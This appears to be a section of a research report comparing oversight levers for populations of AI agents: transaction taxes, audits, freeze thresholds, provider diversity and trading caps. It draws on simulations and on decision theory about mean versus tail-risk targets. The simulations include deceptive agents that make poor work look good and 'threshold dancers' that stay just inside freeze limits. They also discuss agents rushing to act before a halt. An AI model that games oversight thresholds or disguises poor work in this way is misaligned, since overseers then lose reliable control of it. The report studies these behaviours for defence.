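Besides judging agents' actions one at a time, an overseer can tax their transactions, audit a sample, freeze agents that misbehave, or spread the population over several models. The evidence on these interventions comes mostly from simulations, and two from 2026 cover the widest range. One scores interventions by average harm, the other by a tail measure of market losses.

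### Average harm in small groups of agents

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduce SWARM, a simulation in which small groups of agents propose deals to one another. SWARM does not label a deal simply good or bad. It estimates the probability p that the deal is beneficial, starting from a score v between −1 and 1. Progress on the task supplies 40% of the score. The amount of rework, the verdicts of automated checks and the other party's engagement supply 20% each. Then

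p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v))

Toxicity, the main measure of harm, is the average of 1 − p over all the deals that agents accept. Because v stays between −1 and 1, toxicity lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so even a population of perfect agents would score 0.12. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they have not calibrated the formula against human judgements. Toxicity can therefore help compare settings, but it does not measure the real share of harmful deals.

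SWARM has seven levers:

- a tax on each transaction
- a circuit breaker, which freezes an agent for a time when its running toxicity passes a threshold
- random audits, with fines for violations
- reputation decay, which makes past good behaviour count for less
- a charge for the harm that a deal is expected to do to outsiders
- a deposit that agents lose if they commit violations
- collusion detection, which penalises pairs of agents that deal with each other unusually often

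The scenarios combine these levers with different mixes of agents. Opportunistic agents cut corners, deceptive ones make poor work look good, and adversarial ones try to cause harm. Adaptive adversaries behave well for a while after a freeze, and "threshold dancers" aim to stay just inside the limit.

| Scenario | Agents | Tax | Freeze threshold | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 0 | none | none |
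| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 10% | 0.35 | 25% |
| Adaptive governance | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Red team | 4 honest, 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversaries | 5% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Misalignment sweep | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Threshold dancers | 2 honest, 3 cautious reciprocators, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% |
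| Collusion detection | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | none |

Toxicity was 0.300 under both strict governance and the baseline, but welfare, the total of the agents' payoffs, was 40.2% lower under strict governance (108.5 against 181.4). Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the strict rules greatly reduced welfare without improving safety.

That comparison is biased against the rules because the strict scenario has an extra opportunist and an adversary, so equal toxicity could mean that the rules offset a worse population. The two welfare totals are also not on the same scale, because a beneficial deal in the strict scenario is worth 2.5 units instead of 2, and a harmful one causes 3 units of outside harm instead of 2.

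### One lever at a time

The ablations are more informative because each varies one lever and holds everything else fixed. The first four rows below use the strict scenario, and the last uses a separate scenario. Each row lists values in the same order as the settings.

| Lever | Settings | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30% | 0.294, 0.297, 0.300, 0.304, 0.307, 0.313 | 136, 121, 109, 99, 91, 72 |
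| Freeze threshold | 0.80, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.327, 0.327, 0.333, 0.300, 0.335 | 147, 147, 144, 109, 38 |
| Audit rate | 0, 5, 10, 25, 50% | 0.299, 0.299, 0.300, 0.300, 0.300 | 112, 112, 109, 109, 107 |
| Reputation kept each round | 100, 95, 90, 80, 70% | 0.292, 0.295, 0.299, 0.302, 0.303 | 118, 114, 110, 108, 108 |
| Outside harm charged to each agent | 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 100% | 0.315 at every setting | 262, 229, 163, 97, 31, −68 |

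Tightening the circuit breaker's threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300, well outside the variation between seeds, but also lowered welfare by 26%. The drop in toxicity contradicts the headline claim that strict governance did not improve safety. However, 0.35 was the only one of the five thresholds that helped. At 0.20, toxicity was slightly higher than with a loose breaker, and welfare collapsed. The likely reason, given in an appendix, is that honest agents have an average toxicity of about 0.26, so a threshold of 0.20 would freeze them as well.

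Audits and taxes had little chance to work because the agents follow fixed scripts and do not change their behaviour to avoid a fine. The simulation therefore cannot measure deterrence, which is the main purpose of an audit.

The charge for outside harm has the same problem. Toxicity was identical to four decimal places at every setting, so the agents made the same deals and only the accounting changed. The fall in welfare from 262 to −68 also overstates the damage. Welfare leaves out the harm at the 0% setting, where nobody pays for it, and subtracts it twice at 100%, where both parties to a deal pay for all of it. Subtracting it once gives about 97, the figure at the 50% setting, which is the net benefit to agents and outsiders together at every setting. In a companion simulation, adding an acceptance threshold that adapted to the quality of deals cut toxicity by 34%, so charging for harm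 may work when agents can respond.

The threshold dancer scenario had the highest welfare of any scenario (354.8) and a toxicity of 0.353, but it failed the study's success criteria in all five runs. Aiersilan and Savitt take this as evidence that agents can exploit fixed thresholds. But the freeze threshold in this scenario was 0.80, close to the highest toxicity the formula allows, so almost any agent would have avoided being frozen. A fairer test would put the same agents under a threshold of 0.35.

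### Why SWARM cannot measure the tail

In the red-team scenario, trading stopped after an early period of exploitation. Toxicity was 0.308, barely above the baseline, because the average covers only accepted deals and there were none after trading stopped.

A deeper limitation is that SWARM counts each deal's harm as an expected value, (1 − p) × h, where h is the harm done by a bad deal. It therefore reports the same toxicity and harm whether deals fail independently or all fail together, although tail harm is much larger when they fail together. As a result, these measures can't show whether a lever makes failures more or less likely to coincide.

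With five seeds per setting and at most ten agents, the runs would show little of the tail anyway. This looks fixable because the main experiments ran on a laptop. Someone could draw an actual outcome for each deal, add a shock that hits many agents at once, and repeat each setting thousands of times.

### Tail losses in a simulated stock market

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates AI agents that manage money for individual investors. Each trading day has four steps:

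1. Every agent forms a view of 20 stocks. The view combines a part common to all AI models, a part specific to the agent's model provider, and a part specific to the client.
2. Agents update their target portfolios when clients talk to them, which happens more often after large market moves.
3. Automated risk rules check every portfolio. Half the agents sell shares when estimated volatility rises too high, and 30% halve their holdings when a client's losses exceed 15%.
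4. The agents' orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next day's checks.

The returns come from 8,312 days of real US stock prices between 1990 and 2022. Providers' market shares match chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest provider had 80.5%. The overlap between models comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which found that about half the variance in a typical model's trading errors would remain even after averaging over many models. The simulated agents follow rules and are not language models.

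The main measure is the agent-caused fall in the share index over five days that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This is a 99% VaR, so, as described earlier, it doesn't reflect how large the falls beyond that threshold are. It is also noisy, because a five-year run has about 1,260 overlapping five-day periods and the worst 1% is about 13 of them, which may belong to only a few crashes. With agents managing 5% of the market, the measure was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another. When testing levers, Kohli reduces this noise by running each one on the same random draws as the baseline.

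As the agents' share of the market grew from 1% to 15%, the tail measure rose from 0.62% to 2.16%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only that would have seen almost no sign of the increase. In one ten-year run, volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market.

### Levers on trading and levers on opinions

Kohli tested interventions that diversify agents' views and others that change how agents trade. Client welfare here is the yearly return after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

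| Lever | Change in tail measure | Change in client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| More personalised views | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise in views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
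| Cap on agents' total trading on busy days | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Slower trades, varied rules and cap together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

The agents' views had little effect on the index because they mostly moved money between stocks. An agent that dislikes one company sells its shares and buys another's. The whole market falls when many agents reduce their total stock holdings at once, and in the simulation the risk rules make them do so.

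More varied views can even make a market-wide fall slightly worse. In the model, prices move roughly with the square root of net orders. Suppose risk rules make the agents sell a total of 4 units of each of two stocks. Each price falls by 2, and so does the index. If the agents also all prefer the first stock and move 5 units into it from the second, net orders are +1 and −9. The first price then rises by 1, the second falls by 3, and the index falls by only 1. If the agents instead disagree about which stock is better, their switches cancel out and the index falls by 2.

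Shared views instead cause crowding in individual stocks. When Kohli let agents make larger bets on their views, the 99th percentile of five-day moves relative to the index rose from 3.27% to 4.45%, while the index measure stayed about the same. Personalised views then reduced these moves by 15% but raised the index measure by 17%. An overseer who targets the tail rather than the mean therefore also has to choose which tail to reduce.

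The most effective change to trading depends on the agents' risk rule. When every agent used a volatility rule, varying the settings among agents cut the tail measure by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent used a loss limit, slower trading cut it by 34% and varying the settings made no clear difference. Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the opposite. In the full model, volatility rules respond mainly to market turbulence that slower trading cannot remove, and loss limits already take effect at different times because clients hold different portfolios.

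The cap works partly by interfering with normal trading. The version in the table applied on 14.6% of days. The strictest version cut the tail measure by 59% but applied on 54.4% of days. When the agents also traded more slowly and used varied rules, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days.

### When the number of providers does matter

Reliance on one model can still be harmful, despite the zero for ten equal providers. In a separate test, Kohli fed one provider's agents false, pessimistic information for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider received the false information, the fall was about the same with ten equal providers as with one dominant provider.

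The comparison of levers doesn't include failures of a shared model, so it doesn't measure how well diversification limits them. This omission explains most of the apparent conflict with Nagaraj and Lee, who call for prevention and whose common shock is such a failure. Using several providers protects against a fault at one of them, but not against risk rules that make all the agents sell at once.

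The number of providers was also a poor warning sign. Across 80 simulated economies that Kohli held back for testing, a measure of provider concentration explained none of the variation in later tail losses, while an index based on the agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of price impact explained 56%.

The combined package cut the tail measure by 59% to 70% under 14 changes to the model's assumptions, but its effect on client welfare was too uncertain to call positive or negative. Under a more extreme assumption about how far other traders withdraw in a crisis, one of three baseline economies collapsed completely, while all three with the package survived. That result matters more for a worst-case target than any percentage in the table, although it is based on a single collapse.

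Kohli also replayed past crises. With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash was 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the package, although the second figure could plausibly be zero. The agents made the 2008 crash 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. All these results depend on a model of how agents would trade, since no large record of their actual trades exists yet.

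### Trading that speeds up before a halt

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the crash of 1987. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

A halt can encourage the behaviour it is supposed to stop. Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the "magnet effect" and derive it from a model. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes Chen and colleagues' data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely. The pattern fits the model, although a steep fall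 might bring more trading and volatility even without a breaker.

The clearest failure of a circuit breaker was in China, which introduced one with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts contributed to volatility and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

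The US halts on four days in March 2020 seem to have worked better, at least in the exchanges' own assessments. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concludes that they calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of representatives of exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from trading firms. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

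However, these four days are a weak test. According to the MWCB Working Group's timeline, three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after a single second, so a rush had little time to build up. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March. On the other three days, it closed further down than the 7% that had triggered the halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds mixed effects, with volatility rising immediately after trading resumed, but purchases of the worst-hit stocks rising too.

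Whether a circuit breaker helps may depend on its design. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the magnet-effect study, told Vereckey that a threshold should allow for a market's normal volatility, and that one set too tight could backfire. SWARM's 0.20 threshold was too tight in this way, because it was below the normal toxicity of honest agents. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that basing the halt on volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect.

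Neither SWARM's strict scenario nor Kohli's market could produce a magnet effect, because their agents do not anticipate a freeze or a cap. Language-model agents that knew the threshold might hurry to act before reaching it. If so, real breakers would work less well than the simulated ones.

### Other simulations of agent populations

Tail measures for whole populations are hard to find outside Nagaraj and Lee's models and the network-defence experiment described earlier. Studies that use real language models usually report averages.

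Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, had 15 agents act as depositors who could leave their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it failed in 77% of runs. When agents could form coalitions whose members committed to stay, the bank failed in 26% of runs. In a second design, the bank asked depositors to sign an agreement, without paying them, and failures fell to 29%.

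Fu and colleagues tested seven models with five runs each, and all the agents in a run used the same model. On a welfare scale from 0 to 1, coalitions averaged 0.74 and agreements 0.62. But with coalitions, one of the GPT models lost the bank in every run and scored 0, while the lowest score for any model with agreements was 0.09. Someone who wanted to minimise average harm would therefore choose coalitions, while someone who wanted the best result for the worst model would choose agreements. This reversal depends on a single surviving bank in five runs, so it illustrates the problem but does not settle which design is safer. Because no run mixed models, the experiment also does not test diversity.

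Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a market for one stock. With accurate information, the average gap between the price and the stock's true value shrank as more language models took part. When every trader read the same false commentary, the gap grew to five to seven times the baseline. If such commentary is rare, switching to language models could reduce average harm but increase tail harm. Ross and colleagues did not estimate how likely the false commentary is, so their results don't show the net effect on the average gap.

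More simulation runs would help only if researchers looked at the worst ones. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) simulated agents in three invented healthcare organisations under four sets of rules, with 1,000 runs for each combination so that the averages would be stable. Those runs would also be enough for a rough estimate of the 95% CVaR, the average harm in the worst 5% of runs.

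### The levers compared

In the table below, effects on the mean are changes in SWARM's toxicity and effects on the tail are changes in Kohli's 99% quantile, unless the row states otherwise. An empty cell means the row's study did not measure that effect. No lever has a measured effect in both columns.

| Lever | Effect on mean | Effect on tail | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax, raised from 0 to 30% | +7% | | Weak: scripted agents, five seeds |
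| Random audits, raised from 0 to 50% | No clear change | | Weak: agents cannot respond to fines |
| Freezing agents at a toxicity of 0.35 | −8% | | Weak: four other thresholds did not help |
| Reputation decay, raised from 0 to 30% a round | +4% | | Weak: scripted agents, five seeds |
| Charging agents for outside harm | No change | | Weak: agents cannot respond to the charge |
| Ten equal model providers | | 0% | Moderate: no provider fails in this test |
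| Ten equal providers, one of them compromised | | Largest index fall 82% smaller | Limited: one type of shock, four seeds |
| More personalised views | | +6% | Moderate: paired runs, but only six seeds |
| Spreading trades over five days | | −24% | Moderate: 18 paired seeds, rule-based agents |
| Varying the settings of risk rules | | −52% | Moderate: 18 paired seeds, rule-based agents |
| Capping agents' total trading | | −35% | Moderate: agents do not anticipate the cap |
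| Slower trades, varied rules and cap together | | −63% | Moderate: similar under 14 other assumptions |
| Stock-market trading halts | | Disputed | Real markets, but few halts |
| Depositor coalitions | Bank failures down from 77% to 26% of runs | | Limited: real language models, five runs per model |

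## Arguments for average, tail and worst-case targets

Experiments and simulations can show that an intervention lowers one measure of harm and leaves another unchanged, but they cannot settle which measure an overseer should care about. Economists and philosophers have argued over that choice for decades, mostly in debates about public investment, climate change and new technologies.

### The mean and the independence axiom

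The simplest argument for minimising mean harm is that the mean already includes disasters, each in proportion to its probability and size. In the opening example, a 2% chance of an extra 200 million dollars of harm contributes 4 million to the mean of 14 million. An overseer who gives rare failures more weight than this will pay more to avoid a dollar of expected harm from them than from common failures, and will probably end up with more total harm over many years.

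The formal version of this argument rests on the independence axiom. If an overseer prefers option A to option B, the axiom requires them to prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy this axiom and a few less controversial ones ranks options by their average utility on some scale.

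CVaR violates the independence axiom. Suppose an overseer can pay 60 million dollars to remove a 2% chance of a 200-million-dollar failure. The 95% CVaR of the failure is 80 million, so an overseer who minimises CVaR pays. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the agents will run, and the overseer pays only if they do. The chance of a failure drops to 1% and its CVaR to 40 million, but the CVaR of paying stays at 60 million because the payment occurs in half of all cases. The overseer now prefers not to pay, although the coin toss has nothing to do with how well the protection works. An overseer who minimised the mean would refuse both times, because the expected payment exceeds the expected loss from failure, by 60 million to 4 million without the coin toss and by 30 million to 2 million with it.

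Many people break the axiom too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the best-known case, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The only difference between the two choices is that both options include an 89% chance of nothing in the first and an 89% chance of $1 million in the second. The axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers the chance of $5 million in the first choice to prefer the gamble in the second. Defenders of the axiom can call the common pattern a mistake, or argue that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than winning nothing otherwise.

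Even if the axiom is right, the overseer does not have to average dollars. Someone who thinks a loss of 200 million dollars is more than 20 times as bad as a loss of 10 million can build that into the scale of harm and then minimise the mean. But a curved scale can have strange consequences. The Encyclopedia cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin about people who maximise average utility. If they would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any amount.

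### When a state can ignore risk

Risk aversion matters little when enough people share a loss. Private investors adjust for risk, but Arrow and Lind (1970) concluded in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* that a government can ignore a risk that the public as a whole bears. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their explanation that the result depends on spreading each risk over many people, not on pooling many investments.

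If n people share a loss equally, the variance that each person bears falls as 1/n². Adding up n people gives

total cost of risk ≈ a × σ² / (2n)

where σ² is the variance of the loss and a is each person's aversion to risk. Take a 2% chance of losing 200 million dollars, and people who earn 50,000 dollars and have a moderate aversion to risk (a = 1/50,000). If 100,000 of them share the loss, the risk costs about 78,000 dollars on top of the expected loss of 4 million. If 100 million share it, the risk costs 78 dollars.

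Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, show that this argument requires the government to collect all the gains and compensate all the losses. The loss also has to be independent of people's other income, and each person's share has to shrink towards zero as the population grows. Harm from agents could break any of these conditions. A leak of medical records falls on the patients, who might not be compensated. A failure that stopped payment systems would also lower incomes across the country. Some harms, such as damage to a shared natural resource, do not get smaller for each person when more people share them.

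This last problem is less serious if the fall in income is small. With the same attitude to risk, losing a dollar when everyone's income is 5% lower does about 5% more harm, so the mean needs only a 5% correction. If incomes halved, each dollar would count double. Arrow and Lind's argument therefore holds for most of the failures in this report's examples, provided the state compensates the victims, but not for a failure large enough to damage the whole economy.

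It also holds for a state but not for a small company, whose few owners would each bear a large share. So a regulator and an operator could agree on every probability and still have good reasons to choose different targets.

For both, the mean includes disasters only if the estimate does, and most ten-year records of the example population would leave them out.

### Ruin and risk-weighted utility

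The usual argument for a tail target starts from losses too large to recover from. An operator with 150 million dollars of capital might pay for 10 million of routine harm every year out of its income, but a failure year would bankrupt it and end its future profits. An overseer could count those lost profits as harm and keep minimising the mean. Ruin is therefore a reason to measure harm fully, and it supports extra weight on the tail only if ruin is worse than the total value of what it destroys.

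*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* reviews studies of whether people are averse to catastrophe, meaning that they prefer the less spread-out of two distributions of losses with the same mean. Such a person would prefer one certain death to a 1% chance of 100 deaths. The review finds more evidence against this preference than for it. This makes it harder to justify a tail target by appealing to public opinion, though what people prefer does not settle what an overseer ought to do.

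Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a different justification. Someone choosing between music school and law school might know how good each career would be, and how likely success is, without having decided how much to risk for a small chance of the better one. For Buchak this attitude to risk is a separate ingredient of rational choice, and reasonable people can differ about it. The theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a population with an ordinary level of harm and a failure level,

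risk-weighted harm = failure harm − r(probability of an ordinary year) × (failure harm − ordinary harm)

If r(p) = p, the result is the mean. Buchak illustrates a cautious attitude with r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. In the opening example, this raises the result from 14 million dollars to 210 − 0.9604 × 200 = 17.9 million. Segmentation lowers it to 12.0 million and spot checks to 12.9 million, so even this mild caution makes segmentation the better lever, although spot checks have the lower mean. With r(p) = p^1.5, spot checks would still rank first.

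CVaR also fits the formula if r stays at zero up to τ and then rises in a straight line to 1. But Buchak argues that every scenario should count to some degree, while the 95% CVaR gives no weight to the best 95% of outcomes. The theory therefore supports a mixture of the mean and CVaR more strongly than it supports CVaR alone.

Buchak adds that when people decide on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk they do not know, they should presume that the person is as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. A regulator who followed this principle would give much more weight to tail harm, but the principle leaves open how much caution is reasonable. Buchak also observes that differences in attitude to risk matter less when a gamble is repeated. A single coin toss for 10 dollars is a gamble, but a thousand tosses reliably pay an average of about 5 dollars each. Overseers with different attitudes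 to risk should therefore agree about independent routine errors and disagree mainly about failures with a common cause.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the far tail can determine the result even for someone who cares only about average utility. Weitzman calls this argument the dismal theorem.

1. Future growth in consumption follows a distribution such as a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. Society has to estimate the width from a limited amount of data.
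2. Because the true width could be much larger than the estimate, the forecast has a heavier tail than the bell curve. The probability of a collapse falls only as a power of its size, measured on a logarithmic scale.
3. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially on the same scale, because people who have almost nothing need it desperately.
4. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite, however much data society has.

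Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. The model sets a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If that amount is 100 times yearly consumption, the calculation has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the losses go up to 99.9%. The expected value grows without limit as the amount rises, so the policy advice depends heavily on an unknown number.

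The theorem shows that a calculation of mean harm can depend on where the analyst cuts off the tail. It is not an argument for CVaR, which is never smaller than the mean and so would be infinite too. The theorem also requires open-ended losses. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible global disasters comparable to the worst climate change, but the theorem would not apply to a population of agents whose losses are limited by a firm spending cap. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas about heavy-tailed uncertainty than to the particular mathematics.

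*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) objects to the assumptions. If harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of collision is one in 10²⁰. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny chances of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

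In a simplified version, the theorem holds only if relative risk aversion exceeds 1 plus the tail index of falls in consumption. Nordhaus estimated the index from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was 4.2 for falls of more than about 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Risk aversion would therefore have to exceed 5.2 or 3.4 respectively, but Weitzman treats 2 as plausible. This is good evidence that wars and depressions do not meet the theorem's condition. It is weaker evidence about a global collapse, because no such dataset could contain one.

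Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they might dominate expected harm without affecting what anyone should do. The useful test is whether the best decision keeps changing as the analyst includes rarer events. A planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings might consider earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. If the best distance stops changing, the planner can ignore anything rarer. An overseer of agents could apply the same test to a list of failures.

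### Arbitrary levels and changing plans

None of these arguments shows that 95% is the right level for CVaR. The level can change which method does better. In one case, spot checks beat segmentation at the 90% level but lost at 95% because the common failure was ten times rarer.

CVaR also doesn't measure harm below the quantile. Suppose that harm is 10 million dollars in 90% of years and 50 million in the rest. If harm in the ordinary years rises to 40 million, the mean goes from 14 million to 41 million, but the 95% CVaR stays at 50 million, so an overseer who looked only at CVaR would have no reason to object to the increase.

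A subtler problem is that plans based on CVaR can change over time even if nothing unexpected happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most widely discussed worry about theories that give up independence. Replacing the coin toss in the earlier example with a regulator's decision shows how it happens.

- In January, the regulator is equally likely to approve or reject the agents. The overseer has a contract to pay 60 million dollars for protection if they run. The 95% CVaR is 60 million with the contract and 40 million without it, so the overseer would pay 10 million to cancel.
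- In February, the regulator approves. The CVaR is now 80 million without protection and 60 million with it, so the overseer would pay another 10 million to get the contract back.

The overseer ends up with the original contract and 20 million dollars less. The approval was one of the two outcomes the January plan allowed for, so the overseer learned nothing about the agents to justify the change.

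An overseer who anticipates this can avoid the loss by committing to the January plan, but must then leave the agents unprotected in February, when buying protection would minimise CVaR. The overseer can instead calculate CVaR backwards, one stage at a time. This method assigns 60 million to the February decision, because the overseer will buy protection then, and has the overseer keep the contract in January. The plan is consistent, but the January figure is no longer the CVaR of total harm, and repeating the calculation over many stages can make the overseer extremely cautious. Minimising the mean avoids the conflict between the January and February decisions. For an overseer who reviews a population every month, this conflict is a more serious objection to CVaR than the choice of level.

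### Unknown probabilities and adversaries

Calculating the mean or CVaR requires probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but don't know their probabilities. One answer is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein earlier discussed its appeal for potentially catastrophic risks such as global warming in *Laws of Fear*.

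The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, describes a choice between two options whose probabilities are unknown. One brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and the other brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second. Gardiner borrows three conditions for choosing this way from John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could lead to an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

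Economists have objected that maximin implies infinite aversion to risk, since a regulator following it would give up any gain to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein rejects this objection because maximin is meant for cases where the regulator doesn't know the probabilities. He takes two other problems more seriously. The first is that regulators can usually put at least a range on a probability. The second is that they care a great deal about what a precaution costs, and banning a useful technology could prevent large benefits as well as harms.

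Maximin can also use up the budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic. Following maximin, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and nothing on the other hazards, even those with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and avoiding it requires little sacrifice. Sunstein also supports strong protection against a genuine catastrophe, even if its probability is unknown, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

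Adversaries are a better reason to look at the worst case, because past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will do after studying the defences to find where they are weakest. Suppose an attacker can choose between two systems, and a successful attack would cost $100 million on the first and $50 million on the second. The overseer has one team, which stops any attack on the system it guards. If the team always guards the first system, the attacker hits the second and causes $50 million in harm. If the team instead chooses at random, guarding the first system two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, the expected harm is about $33 million whichever system the attacker chooses.

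The random schedule is the best defence in expectation, but it raises the largest possible loss from 50 million to 100 million. An overseer who took "minimise the worst outcome" literally would reject it. Against an adversary, minimising expected harm under the attacker's best strategy makes more sense than minimising the single largest loss.

A worst-case target also depends on who writes the list of scenarios. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic helps, but as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. Making a disaster rarer, as release testing does in the opening example, also doesn't count toward the target. That may be acceptable if probabilities are completely unknown, but it is hard to defend once engineers have good evidence that a test catches half of all faulty updates.

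### Low stakes and high stakes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings, which helps show when average harm is a sufficient target. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so only average performance over a long period counts. If an AI system starts to behave badly there, its developers can collect examples and retrain it before the harm adds up. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can do serious damage before anyone can respond, and later training can't undo it.

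Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter, and k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on new data. In the low-stakes setting, the goal is to keep the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as T grows. The system can do at most about ρk damage before retraining, and the setting is low-stakes only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

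For a population of agents, k has to include the decisions of every copy. A 500-dollar mistake by one agent is a low-stakes problem. If a million copies of the same model make that mistake on the same afternoon, the loss reaches 500 million dollars before anyone can retrain the model. Copying an agent can therefore turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one without making any single decision more important.

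Spending caps can lower ρ, and staggered updates and automatic halts can lower k. If these safeguards work, the overseer can go back to minimising the mean of the remaining harm. Fast retraining does not help with irreversible actions, which still have to be prevented.

Christiano presents the low-stakes setting as an easier research problem to solve first, not as a description of the world. He warns that it can still be dangerous, because a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. An overseer who relies on averages therefore needs a measure of harm that detects slow damage.

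### Frequent harm to people who are already badly off

Some AI harms, such as biased lending, are common and fall on the same people repeatedly. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2023) argues that policymakers are responsible for both these harms and rare, society-wide ones. Kolt worries that regulation concentrates on the everyday harms and neglects the rare ones. Oversight that targets tail harm can instead neglect the everyday harms.

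Suppose a benefits agency's agents wrongly take 500 dollars a year from each of 10,000 poor claimants, or 5 million dollars in total. Ending these losses would lower the 95% CVaR by 5 million. So would reducing the yearly chance of a 200-million-dollar failure from 2% to 1.875%, because the 95% CVaR weights expected harm from the failure 20 times as heavily as steady harm. The mean would fall by 5 million in the first case but only 250,000 in the second. An overseer with a tail target would be indifferent between the two, and would choose the slight reduction in risk if it cost any less.

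Minimising the mean treats the claimants better in this example, but it is not fair in general. A loss of 500 dollars for someone with an income of 10,000 a year is the same share of income as a loss of 5,000 for someone with 100,000, but a total in dollars counts the second loss ten times as much. An overseer could correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's losses.

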